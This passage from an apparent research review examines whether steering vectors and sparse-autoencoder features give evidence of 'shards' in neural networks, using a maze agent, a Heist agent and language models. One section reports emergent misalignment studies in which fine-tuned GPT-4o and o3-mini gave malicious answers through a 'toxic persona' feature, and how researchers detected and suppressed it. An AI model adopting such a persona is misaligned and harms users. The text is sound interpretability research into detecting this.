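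and finishes the calculation as usual. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ subtracts the vector.

Mini and colleagues tested this on 100 mazes. At each decision square, they recorded the probability of the move toward the cheese. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the move toward the top-right corner. Other moves, such as staying put or turning back, were about as likely as before. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

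The team also checked whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Adding random numbers about as large as the vector's entries made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, whereas the mouse could still find its way to the top right when the cheese vector was subtracted. This control is useful but a little unfair. Activations in this layer depend only on nearby parts of the picture, so the cheese vector is zero far from the cheese, while the random numbers disturb the whole maze. A fairer control would add random numbers only in the cells where the cheese vector is nonzero, or use the difference in activations produced by another small change, such as removing a piece of wall.

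### Hiding the cheese from the network

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector simply stops the network from seeing the cheese. At the starting square, this must be true, because the definition gives

$$x(m, c, p_0) - v_{\text{cheese}} = x(m, \varnothing, p_0)$$

The edited activations are identical to those for a maze without cheese. Later layers get all their information from the edited layer, so the mouse has to behave as if there were no cheese.

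At other squares the equation can fail, because the mouse's own position affects the activations, but only if the mouse is, or started, fairly close to the cheese. Otherwise, no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese, so the cheese changes the layer by the same amount with the mouse at either position, and subtracting that amount removes the cheese's effect exactly.

Mini and colleagues compared the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze with the cheese deleted. In two of the mazes shown, the two mice behave the same way at every square, but in a third they don't. The researchers conclude that describing the subtraction as hiding the cheese is a good approximation but not a complete account.

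One reader of the team's first report was confident that the subtraction stops the mouse from seeing the cheese, and expected it to work in almost any layer. The reader pointed out that subtracting the same difference from the pixels would just erase the cheese from the picture. The layer where the subtraction stops working might then be where the network starts to plan its moves. Turner recalled trying every layer and getting interesting results only from the one the team used, though he hadn't checked recently. His recollection is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because each activation in the earliest layers depends on a smaller patch of the picture, so the subtraction should hide the cheese more exactly there. The test is worth repeating layer by layer, measuring how closely the edited mouse behaves like one in a maze without cheese.

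A shard account predicts the main result because the cheese shard is inactive without its usual input, which leaves the pull toward the corner to determine the move. But almost any account of this network predicts that the mouse will head for the top right when it can't see cheese. To the extent that subtraction hides the cheese, then, a researcher learns little more from it than from deleting the cheese from the picture.

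### The top-right vector

One of Turner's teammates doubted the method and said there should be more than one such vector if it worked. Turner had already failed to find others. He tried again, and his first idea, which he had given a 30% chance of working, succeeded.

The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the very corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze $m$, opened a corridor to the corner to make a second maze $m'$, and computed

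$$v_{\text{corner}} = x(m', c, p_0) - x(m, c, p_0)$$

(The main text of the later paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

In the same set of 100 mazes, adding this vector raised the probability of moving from the decision square toward the corner. In some mazes where the unedited mouse stopped well short of the corner, the edited mouse reached it. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

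Adding more of the vector strengthens the effect, but only up to a point. In one maze, Turner found that half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector a strong one, while five times the vector had little more effect than the whole. At twenty times, the network's moves no longer made sense. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, for reasons he didn't know.

If the vector measured how active a corner shard is, adding it should strengthen the pull toward the corner and subtracting it should weaken that pull, but only the first happened. A commenter suggested that the edit instead changes what the network registers about the maze, without changing the mouse's preferences. Suppose the mouse values cheese and being far up and far right. Turner built the vector from a maze with a path to the corner and one without, so adding it might make the network respond as if there were such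 a path. The corner would then look like a better option to the mouse.

### Why adding and subtracting have different effects

Neither vector works in both directions. The cheese vector matters only when someone subtracts it, and the top-right vector only when someone adds it. A simple toy model can produce all four results. Suppose later layers respond to a signal $y$ with a strength that can't go below 0 or above 1:

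$$r(y) = \min(1, \max(0, y))$$

The network sets negative numbers to zero in many places. This step gives the lower limit, and two such steps together can give the upper limit. Let the cheese signal be 1 when the maze has cheese, and let the path signal be 0 when the maze has no path to the corner. Each vector changes its corresponding signal by 1.

| Signal | Response, unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
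|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, in a maze that has cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path to the corner, in a maze without one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On this model, the asymmetries come from where the test mazes happened to start. If it is right, adding the cheese vector to a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the place where the cheese was, and subtracting the top-right vector from a maze that does have a path to the corner should weaken the pull toward it. The same algebra as before guarantees both results at the starting square of the mazes that supplied the vectors, so the test would have to use other squares and other mazes.

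The signals in the model could describe either the maze or the strength of a desire. For the cheese vector, there is reason to think that they describe the maze. Adding the vector didn't increase the pull toward the cheese, even though the pull was below its upper limit in many mazes. In half of the 100 mazes, the mouse chose the cheese with a probability below 0.81. The record that cheese is present had probably reached its limit, and something else determined how much that record affected the mouse's choice. In the shard account's terms, the cheese vector supplies the cheese shard's input without opening its gate.

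In a network trained with cheese in the top-right 6 by 6 region, adding the cheese vector did increase pursuit of cheese in the one maze that Turner mentions. The upper limit therefore doesn't apply to all these networks, and nobody has explained why this one differs.

Two commenters discussed the same question for the top-right vector. One thought that subtracting the record of a path does nothing when there is no path to record. The other replied that if the vector also included an attraction to the corner, computed from the path, subtracting it should still weaken that attraction. The subtraction didn't weaken it, so the vector looks more like a record of a path than an attraction to the corner. The second commenter suggested repeating the edit in later layers, where the attraction might appear separately.

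### Transfer between mazes

A vector that represents a motivation should work in mazes other than the one used to compute it. The cheese vector does so only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. Mini and colleagues show that the vector works in a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place. In another maze, with the cheese elsewhere, it had no effect.

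This counts against a single direction for seeking cheese. If the network had one, any maze's cheese vector should contain it, and subtracting that vector should weaken the pursuit of cheese everywhere. Turner's requirement of compositional representation would hold only in a modified form, such as

$$x = g \, W_{\text{cheese}}(c) + k \, W_{\text{corner}}$$

where the cheese direction depends on the cheese's position $c$, because the patch of activity in channels such as 55 moves with the cheese.

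The top-right vector transfers better between mazes. The vector from one maze attracted the mouse to the top-right corner of a second maze. In a third maze, the mouse didn't quite reach the corner, but it moved as though something were pushing it up and then right. When Turner added the vector from a small maze in a large one, the mouse went competently to the middle of the large maze.

That last result is probably the most informative of the three. Small mazes are centred in the picture with padding around them, so a corridor at the top right of a small maze is near the centre of a large one. If the vector meant "go to the top right", its effect should not depend on the size of the maze it came from. Instead, the mouse seems to have gone roughly where the corridor had been in the picture. The top-right vector may therefore transfer between large mazes only because their corners are in the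 same part of the picture. Turner did not test this explanation, but computing vectors from corridors in many different places would test it.

### Using both vectors at once

Turner also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector in the same run. In the maze shown in the paper, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other, and they claim only that the vectors sometimes combine without interference.

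A shard account predicts this result, since one vector removes the cheese shard's input and the other strengthens the corner shard. However, both edits make the mouse less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square. If subtracting the cheese vector already lowers that probability to 0.03, the second vector can't lower it much further. Evidence that the second vector still has an effect has to come from the mouse's behavior elsewhere in the maze, such as whether it stops short of the corner.

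One commenter proposed a better test. Let $f(s,t)$ be the network's later output after someone adds $s$ times the cheese vector and $t$ times the top-right vector. If the effects are independent, then

$$f(s,t) - f(0,0) = [f(s,0) - f(0,0)] + [f(0,t) - f(0,0)]$$

Using log-odds for $f$ would avoid the problem of probabilities near zero, and a researcher could check many values of $s$ and $t$.

Even if the equation held, it wouldn't necessarily be evidence of separate motivations. The cheese and the new corridor are usually in different parts of the picture, so the two vectors mostly change different cells. The effects of deleting the cheese and opening a corridor in the picture itself would probably combine just as well. A harder test would use cheese right next to the corridor, where the two vectors change the same cells.

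### From steering to shards

Turner argues that if a network represents the contexts for its shards as separate directions, as his definition requires, someone should be able to strengthen or weaken one shard by changing one direction, without affecting the other shards. He also takes the discovery of two such directions as evidence of two shards. A member of the Mini et al. team, replying to a reader, said that shard theory claims, among other things, that an agent's goals consist of separately controllable pieces, and thought that the team had found shards.

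If a network contains shards, with separate directions for different motivations, steering along those directions should work. The reverse inference, from successful steering to shards, is much weaker, because a network without shards could also respond to steering. For example, the single-utility mouse described earlier would also stop seeking cheese if an edit hid the cheese from it.

Most of the evidence on this step comes from language models. In May 2023, Turner and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2-XL and called it activation addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the procedure. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, and adds the difference at the position of one token (a word or part of a word) while the model generates text. In one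 example, the prompts were "Love" and "Hate", and the steered model continued a hostile sentence affectionately. Later methods average the difference over many pairs of prompts.

A steering vector's success can't by itself show that a computation meets the third criterion. Steering vectors work in GPT-2-XL, which learned only by predicting text and never received a reward. If their success showed that a network was made of shards, GPT-2-XL would have shards that no reinforcement event had produced, which contradicts the definition of a shard.

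Researchers have since used steering to change language models' truthfulness, personality traits and willingness to refuse requests. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it still isn't clear exactly why steering works. Turner was also puzzled that it worked in the maze network, because he had expected that adding a large vector to a network with many nonlinear steps would disrupt the rest of the calculation.

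### Whether the network uses the direction unaided

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on steering and related methods. One advantage it lists for these methods is that researchers can check a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected. A direction with no effect would fail this test, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds.

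One reason is that an edit can use a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose a layer has three activations. The first records whether there is cheese, but nothing later reads it. The second is always 0, though later layers would respond strongly if it weren't. The third also records the cheese and is the one the network actually uses. With $c$ equal to 1 for cheese and 0 for none,

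$$h = (c, \; 0, \; c), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Suppose we change the activations for a picture without cheese so that their value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ matches that of a picture with cheese. The activations become $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the output is 1, as it would be if cheese were present. The direction seems to carry the network's information about cheese, but the third activation, which the network normally uses, is still 0.

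Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion in a 2024 reply. They argued that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Neither side disputes that such a pathway is possible. They disagree mostly about how often it is a problem in practice.

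This problem is less likely to affect the maze vectors than directions found by optimization. In the toy network, the difference between a real picture with cheese and one without is $(1, 0, 1)$, which doesn't change the inactive pathway. But the problem can still occur when researchers add a vector many times, or add it in a maze unlike the one it came from, because the activations may then take values that no real maze produces.

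### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that many different vectors can change a language model's behaviour in the same way. In experiments on two models and five traits, they perturbed steering vectors at right angles to their original direction, extracted vectors by other methods and varied the prompts, but the results still didn't favour one direction over another. Steering reliably changed the models' behaviour as intended, but they conclude that a vector's success doesn't show that it represents a particular concept. Their experiments covered only layers near the middle of each model, and they did not directly confirm one link between their theory and the measurements.

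*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a task in which a model had to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for London. A steering vector added at the codename could provide this information. Researchers could train such a vector or compute one by subtracting the model's activations on the codename from its activations on the real name. In early layers, the computed difference also performed well. Yet the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it, and retraining from another random start gave another direction.

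A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose only one direction $u$ affects the output, and two vectors each consist of $u$ plus three times some other direction that has no effect. If all of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9}\,\sqrt{1+9}} = 0.1$$

They have identical effects but are almost at right angles to each other.

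Many different vectors could steer the maze network in nearly the same way as the cheese vector. The network's five action probabilities add up to 1, so only four of them can vary freely. For small edits, a vector leaves the probabilities in one picture unchanged if it satisfies four linear equations. Across 100 decision squares, that is at most 400 equations for 32,768 activations, so at least 32,368 dimensions have no effect on those probabilities. Adding any small vector from that space to the cheese vector would give nearly the same results. Singling out one direction from the action probabilities alone would take at least 8,192 pictures.

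Control experiments with random directions address a different worry, that the choice of direction hardly matters. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes a model's behaviour by rotating its activations within a plane defined by two directions. Replacing one of these with a random direction made steering noticeably worse in most of the models, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to control. The direction does matter, then, but this was a mild test. The plane still contained the direction found for the behaviour, so even a model that responded only to that direction could still have been steered.

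### Effects that vary or reverse

A shard is active only in some contexts, but Turner adds the same top-right vector at every square, so the experiment can't show when the network would activate that direction on its own. Testing the first criterion requires measurements from unedited runs.

An average effect can also hide inputs on which the vector has the opposite effect. If a vector raises the log-odds of some behaviour by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other 40%, the average is a rise of 0.8. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that effects in language models varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on a substantial share of inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for one of the answer labels.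 Vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several behaviours they didn't. A year later, Wehner and colleagues listed reliability among the improvements still needed.

A steering vector's effect can vary across inputs and still be consistent with a shard account. If the vector supplies the input to a gated influence, it should have an effect when the gate is open and none when it is closed. A researcher could therefore treat variation as evidence for the first criterion, but only after predicting which inputs would show the effect.

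Some of the failures may come from steering in a straight line when the network's representation is curved. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows this with the days of the week in Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B. The model's activations for the seven days form a rough circle. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the circle, and along the way the model predicts words that aren't days. Steering along the circle moves the prediction smoothly from one day to the next.

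The cheese's position raises the same difficulty. Halfway along the straight line between the activations for cheese on the left and cheese on the right, channel 55 would have a half-strength patch on each side rather than one patch in the middle. No real maze produces that pattern. If steering the mouse along that line failed, it would show that the researcher was wrong to assume the activations for different cheese positions lie on a straight line, but it would be little evidence about whether the mouse has a cheese shard.

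### Other training histories

Turner's test on the related maze networks, which were trained with cheese regions of other sizes, is the closest steering has come to meeting the third criterion. He had avoided looking at these networks before predicting, with 80% confidence, that subtracting the cheese vector would visibly work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on all 13 that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 network and less clean for the 14 by 14 one. The remaining network, trained with cheese always exactly in the corner, ignored cheese even without the subtraction.

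So the cheese vector affects behaviour only in networks whose rewards had required attention to the cheese itself, as shard theory predicts. But this adds little to the behavioural result, since an edit that hides the cheese can't affect a mouse that already ignores it. The existence of a cheese vector is even weaker evidence of a shard, because removing the cheese from the picture would almost certainly change even an untrained network's activations.

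### Controls for each criterion

To find out whether the network uses a direction unaided, a researcher can remove the natural variation along it. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ is the average of $x \cdot u$ over many pictures, the edit is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u - \mu)\,u$$

Every picture then has the same amount of $u$, an amount the network normally produces. If the mouse behaves as before, the network probably wasn't relying on $u$, however well $u$ works for steering. The researcher would need a separate direction for each position of the cheese.

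Other controls deal with the remaining explanations:

| Criterion | Control | Result that would count against a shard |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific activation | In unedited runs, measure the amount of the direction in contexts named beforehand | It is as large where the shard should be inactive |
| Context-specific activation | Predict which inputs will respond to the vector, and report each effect separately | Responses don't follow the prediction |
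| Causal effect toward an outcome | Add vectors of the same size in the same cells, some random and some from irrelevant changes to the maze | They have the same effect |
| Causal effect toward an outcome | Move the outcome to the other side of the mouse | The vector still favours the same move |
| Causal effect toward an outcome | Make the corresponding change in the picture, such as deleting the cheese | The two edits always agree, which suggests that the vector only changes what the network sees |
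| Traceability to reinforcement events | Repeat the procedure on the untrained network and on networks with other rewards | The vector steers just as well without the rewards that supposedly produced it |

The comparison with an edited picture matters most for the maze network, because both of its vectors were derived from differences between pictures. To find a vector for how strongly the cheese influences the network's choices, a researcher could take the matched pairs of mazes described earlier and subtract one maze's activations from the other's, probably in a later layer.

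## Evidence from sparse features

Both maze vectors came from contrasts that Turner chose, such as a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. This method can only find directions for things someone has thought to contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that finds directions in a layer's activations without anyone choosing contrasts first. It produces many candidate directions at once, sometimes millions, each active on few inputs.

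### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the common form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the two steps are

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

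The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the layer. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

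Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder could rebuild the activations $(0.6, 0.8)$ exactly from the third feature at strength 1, or from the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. This is how an autoencoder can find more features than the layer has activations, which it needs to do if the network uses superposition.

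A shard should be inactive in most situations, but a feature's sparsity alone is no evidence for this first criterion. The training objective forces features to be inactive most of the time, whatever the network is like. Sparse features also look like natural candidates for shards because a researcher can switch one off by setting its strength to zero before decoding, without changing the strengths of the others.

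### An agent with four targets

A master's student at the University of Cape Town extended the work of Mini and colleagues to an agent that has to choose between several targets. The agent plays Heist, a game from the same family as the cheese maze. It collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of 15. After about 800 million steps of training with PPO, the agent almost always succeeded.

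The student first recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze. At each step, the network also processed three other versions of the picture, which differed only in the item at the end of the corridor. The same channels responded to all four items, at a different level for each, whereas a network with a channel for each target should have used different channels. When the student plotted each channel's average activation over the walk, the curves for the four items had an average correlation of 0.956 in one of the last two convolutional layers and 0.931 in the other.

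Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The walls and the agent's movements were identical in all four versions, so the curves would have risen and fallen together in almost any network. The steady gap between the curves is more informative, because only the item could have caused it.

If the level tells the network which item to pursue, then changing the level should change the agent's choice. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. Unedited, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. The edit added the same number to every activation in a layer:

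| Layer edited | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key 94% of the time |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key 52% of the time |
| An earlier layer | +0.30 | Red key 75% of the time |
| The same earlier layer | +0.40 | Gem 12% of the time |

The agent could still find its way around, though it more often failed to collect anything at the most extreme values.

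The student's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent picks up an item, the activations around that item rise towards zero. Over one episode, the average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number would then make the start of the game look like a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next.

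This explains the green key well. It also predicts that larger numbers will send the agent to the red key and then to the gem, but in the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the red key when the student subtracted a number, and the student wasn't sure why. The two results from the earlier layer fit the prediction better, since the number that sent the agent to the gem was larger than the one that sent it to the red key.

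In a more direct test, the student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the items among the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough. Zero is a value that these channels normally take, so this edit is more natural than a large offset. The student's explanation is that zeroing an arm makes it look as though the agent has already finished there. If so, the edit changes the agent's record of the maze, as moving the patch in channel 55 does.

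Each channel might still have been a mixture of several features, one for each target. To check, the student trained five sparse autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well as before when the student replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. But, as with the channels, setting one feature to different values at a single place could send the agent to different items, and no feature was specific to one target.

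This result was partly predictable from how the encoder works. Suppose the targets differ only in how strong the activations are along one direction. The encoder multiplies that strength by a weight, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, so a feature can be active above or below a threshold but not only in a band between two thresholds. With four levels, the two in the middle could never have features of their own, even if later layers treated all four as separate goals. The result does count against the possibility the student wanted to exclude, that each target had its own direction and several directions shared each channel.

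The student also gives some caveats. Most of the successful edits to single channels and features used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces, so they show what the learned weights can do at extreme values, which may differ from what the network does without edits. Most results come from one saved copy of the network. The pattern of negative regions appears in other copies, but the details of individual channels change during training. The study also covers only one game and one small network.

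### Whether this counts against shards

The Cape Town results are good evidence that the layers the student examined don't contain a separate feature for each goal. They are weaker evidence against shards, because a shard is a computation, and two computations can share parts. In the cheese maze, channels 121 and 73 likewise served both the cheese and the corner.

The training rewards also make this agent a poor test. In the standard version of Heist, only the gem gives a reward, and the agent's average of 9.99 is consistent with that. Every reward therefore reinforced the whole sequence of blue, green, red and gem. Shard theory doesn't clearly predict that this training would produce four shards. It could just as well predict one shard that sends the agent to the next item in the sequence. An agent that earned a separate reward for each item, in varying order, would be more informative.

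The evidence fits Turner's definition less well, because that definition requires circuits that can activate independently. A uniform offset changes the agent's attitude to all four items at once. Zeroing an arm removes one attraction and leaves the others, but it separates them by place rather than by goal. From these experiments, the agent seems to have a map of the places it still has to visit and a fairly fixed order for visiting them.

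Other agents do have features tied to narrow situations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets. In each episode, one of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. It tends to try one rule and switch to the other after a rejection. One sparse feature was most active at the start of episodes, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move is right under only one of the rules, and it worked about half the time. Another feature was most active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2.

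Each of these features links a specific situation to a specific action, much like the smallest shards in Udell's account. But Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores as well as to rebuild its activations, which favours features that match actions. They also didn't switch any features off, so the second criterion is untested. The agent learned by imitating successful moves before it learned from rewards, and they didn't analyse the network between those stages, so the features might have formed before the first reward.

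The features were also less selective as a group. For each bucket, Tan and colleagues collected every feature that was right at least 80% of the time it was active. At least one of these features was active for every decision to use that bucket. But when at least one was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the false positives of many features add up.

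### Persona features in language models

Language models allow a stronger causal test. Researchers had found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for the features responsible.

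The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the pretraining data. They then ran the model on 44 questions before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding such a feature's direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

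The strongest of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models' misalignment scores were still zero. Visible misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. So the feature can become more active before the behaviour changes, as one would expect of an influence still too weak to change the answer.

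This is better evidence for the second criterion than the maze vectors, because the steering works in both directions and on many questions that have nothing to do with the training data. But it isn't clear what outcome the feature favours. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. A feature might make the model talk like a villain without making it pursue anything. One test, equivalent to moving the cheese to the other side of the mouse, would be to give the model several versions of a task in which harming the user requires different actions, and check whether the feature increases harm in all of them.

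The third criterion is harder to meet. In the GPT-4o experiments, the models learned by imitating bad answers, without any reward. Wang and colleagues did train another OpenAI model, o3-mini, by rewarding inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it more often mentioned taking on a different persona. They point out that a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than an example answer. The broad effect of such a simple signal suggests that the reward strengthened something already in the model.

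A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), supports this. It identifies a set of persona directions in a model before anyone has trained a misaligned version of it, and compares their effects with those of random directions. If the persona already existed, later training didn't form it, but may have formed the connection that makes it active on ordinary questions. A researcher trying to find a shard in such a model should therefore look for that connection by comparing the contexts that activate the feature before and after the rewards.

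OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examined the features that became less active after the bad training. The feature whose activity fell the most responds strongly to the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that could restore good behaviour when added did little to make the original model misaligned when subtracted.

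OpenAI takes this asymmetry to mean that misaligned personas drive the behaviour while assistant features protect against it. Redundancy among the assistant features would also explain it. If any one of several features is enough to keep the model helpful, restoring one will repair a model that has lost them all, but removing one from a healthy model will change little. Researchers could test this by removing several at once. The same test would be useful for any candidate shard that seems to have no effect when removed alone.

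### How far to trust a sparse feature

The features an autoencoder learns can depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that researchers should treat a set of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model really uses.

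The features that do recur seem to matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

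Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they were not just noise. This can happen when a concept needs several dimensions, because there are many equally good ways to divide it into single directions. For example, one autoencoder might divide the cheese's position in the maze into left and right, and another into four quadrants. Neither set of features would consist of shards, and a researcher would do better to edit the whole subspace.

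Autoencoders can also divide or merge features in misleading ways. One general feature may split into several narrow ones when the autoencoder has more features available. In a related failure called absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a narrower feature covers. Suppose the network represents "cheese" and "cheese near the corner" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2, but a single combined feature can represent the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty on total strength. The general cheese feature is then inactive whenever the cheese is near the corner. A researcher could easily mistake this gap, which the penalty caused, for a shard that switches off there.

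The opposite failure is hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few features merges ones that often occur together. In the training mazes, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so an autoencoder trained on those mazes might learn a single feature for both the cheese and the corner. Training it on mazes with the cheese in any position would reduce that risk.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data, made by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 activations. Some features were much rarer than others. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, a TopK version, recovered 43%. The autoencoders nearly always found the common features and missed the rare ones. Shards should be inactive most of the time, so autoencoders may miss them too. Failing to find a feature for some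 goal is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one.

Their other experiment used real language models, with autoencoders that had some components partly or completely fixed at random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. In a test of whether editing features changes the model's output in the intended way, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the full ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't prove that the features are meaningful. But the experiment doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because one of the restrictions is fairly loose. It lets a feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction is 0.8, and such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some entirely different, learned direction.

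Another problem is that autoencoders can find describable features even in networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. However, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also note earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

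Like the eleven cheese channels, sparse features from the maze network would need to be compared with an untrained copy. A feature that responds only when cheese is near the mouse would be less likely to arise by chance than one that responds to the cheese's colour.

### From activity to influence

A feature can be highly active and have no effect on the output, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select for influence from the start instead of ranking features by activity. For each feature, they estimated a contribution of the form

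$$C_j = (h_j - \bar{h}_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the amount of the feature's direction in the activations, $\bar{h}_j$ is its average over many prompts, and $y$ is the log-probability of a given answer. The contribution is large only if the feature is unusually active and the answer is sensitive to it. They compared misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts and chose the 100 features whose contributions differed most. More of these could steer the model than of the 100 features whose activity had changed most.

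One feature ranked highest for both misaligned answers and answers that inappropriately endorsed a user's beliefs, and it had the strongest steering effect on both. Adding it increased the first by 53% and the second by 40%. In ordinary text, it activates on provocative political writing. As in the Cape Town agent, one part of a network can contribute to behaviours that look separate from outside.

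*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, a method that calculates how much each part of a layer contributes to an output, then trains a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. The method finds groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute to the output together.

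The toy mouse shows why this is closer to what shard theory means by an influence. Let the log-odds of choosing the cheese be $2gc - 1$, where $c$ is 1 when the maze has cheese and the gate $g$ is 1 only when the cheese is near. In an autoencoder trained on activations, $c$ would be active in every maze with cheese. But multiplying $c$ by its gradient gives a contribution of $2g$, which is 2 when the cheese is near and 0 when it is far. This equals the drop in log-odds from deleting the cheese, but the researcher can compute it without editing the picture.

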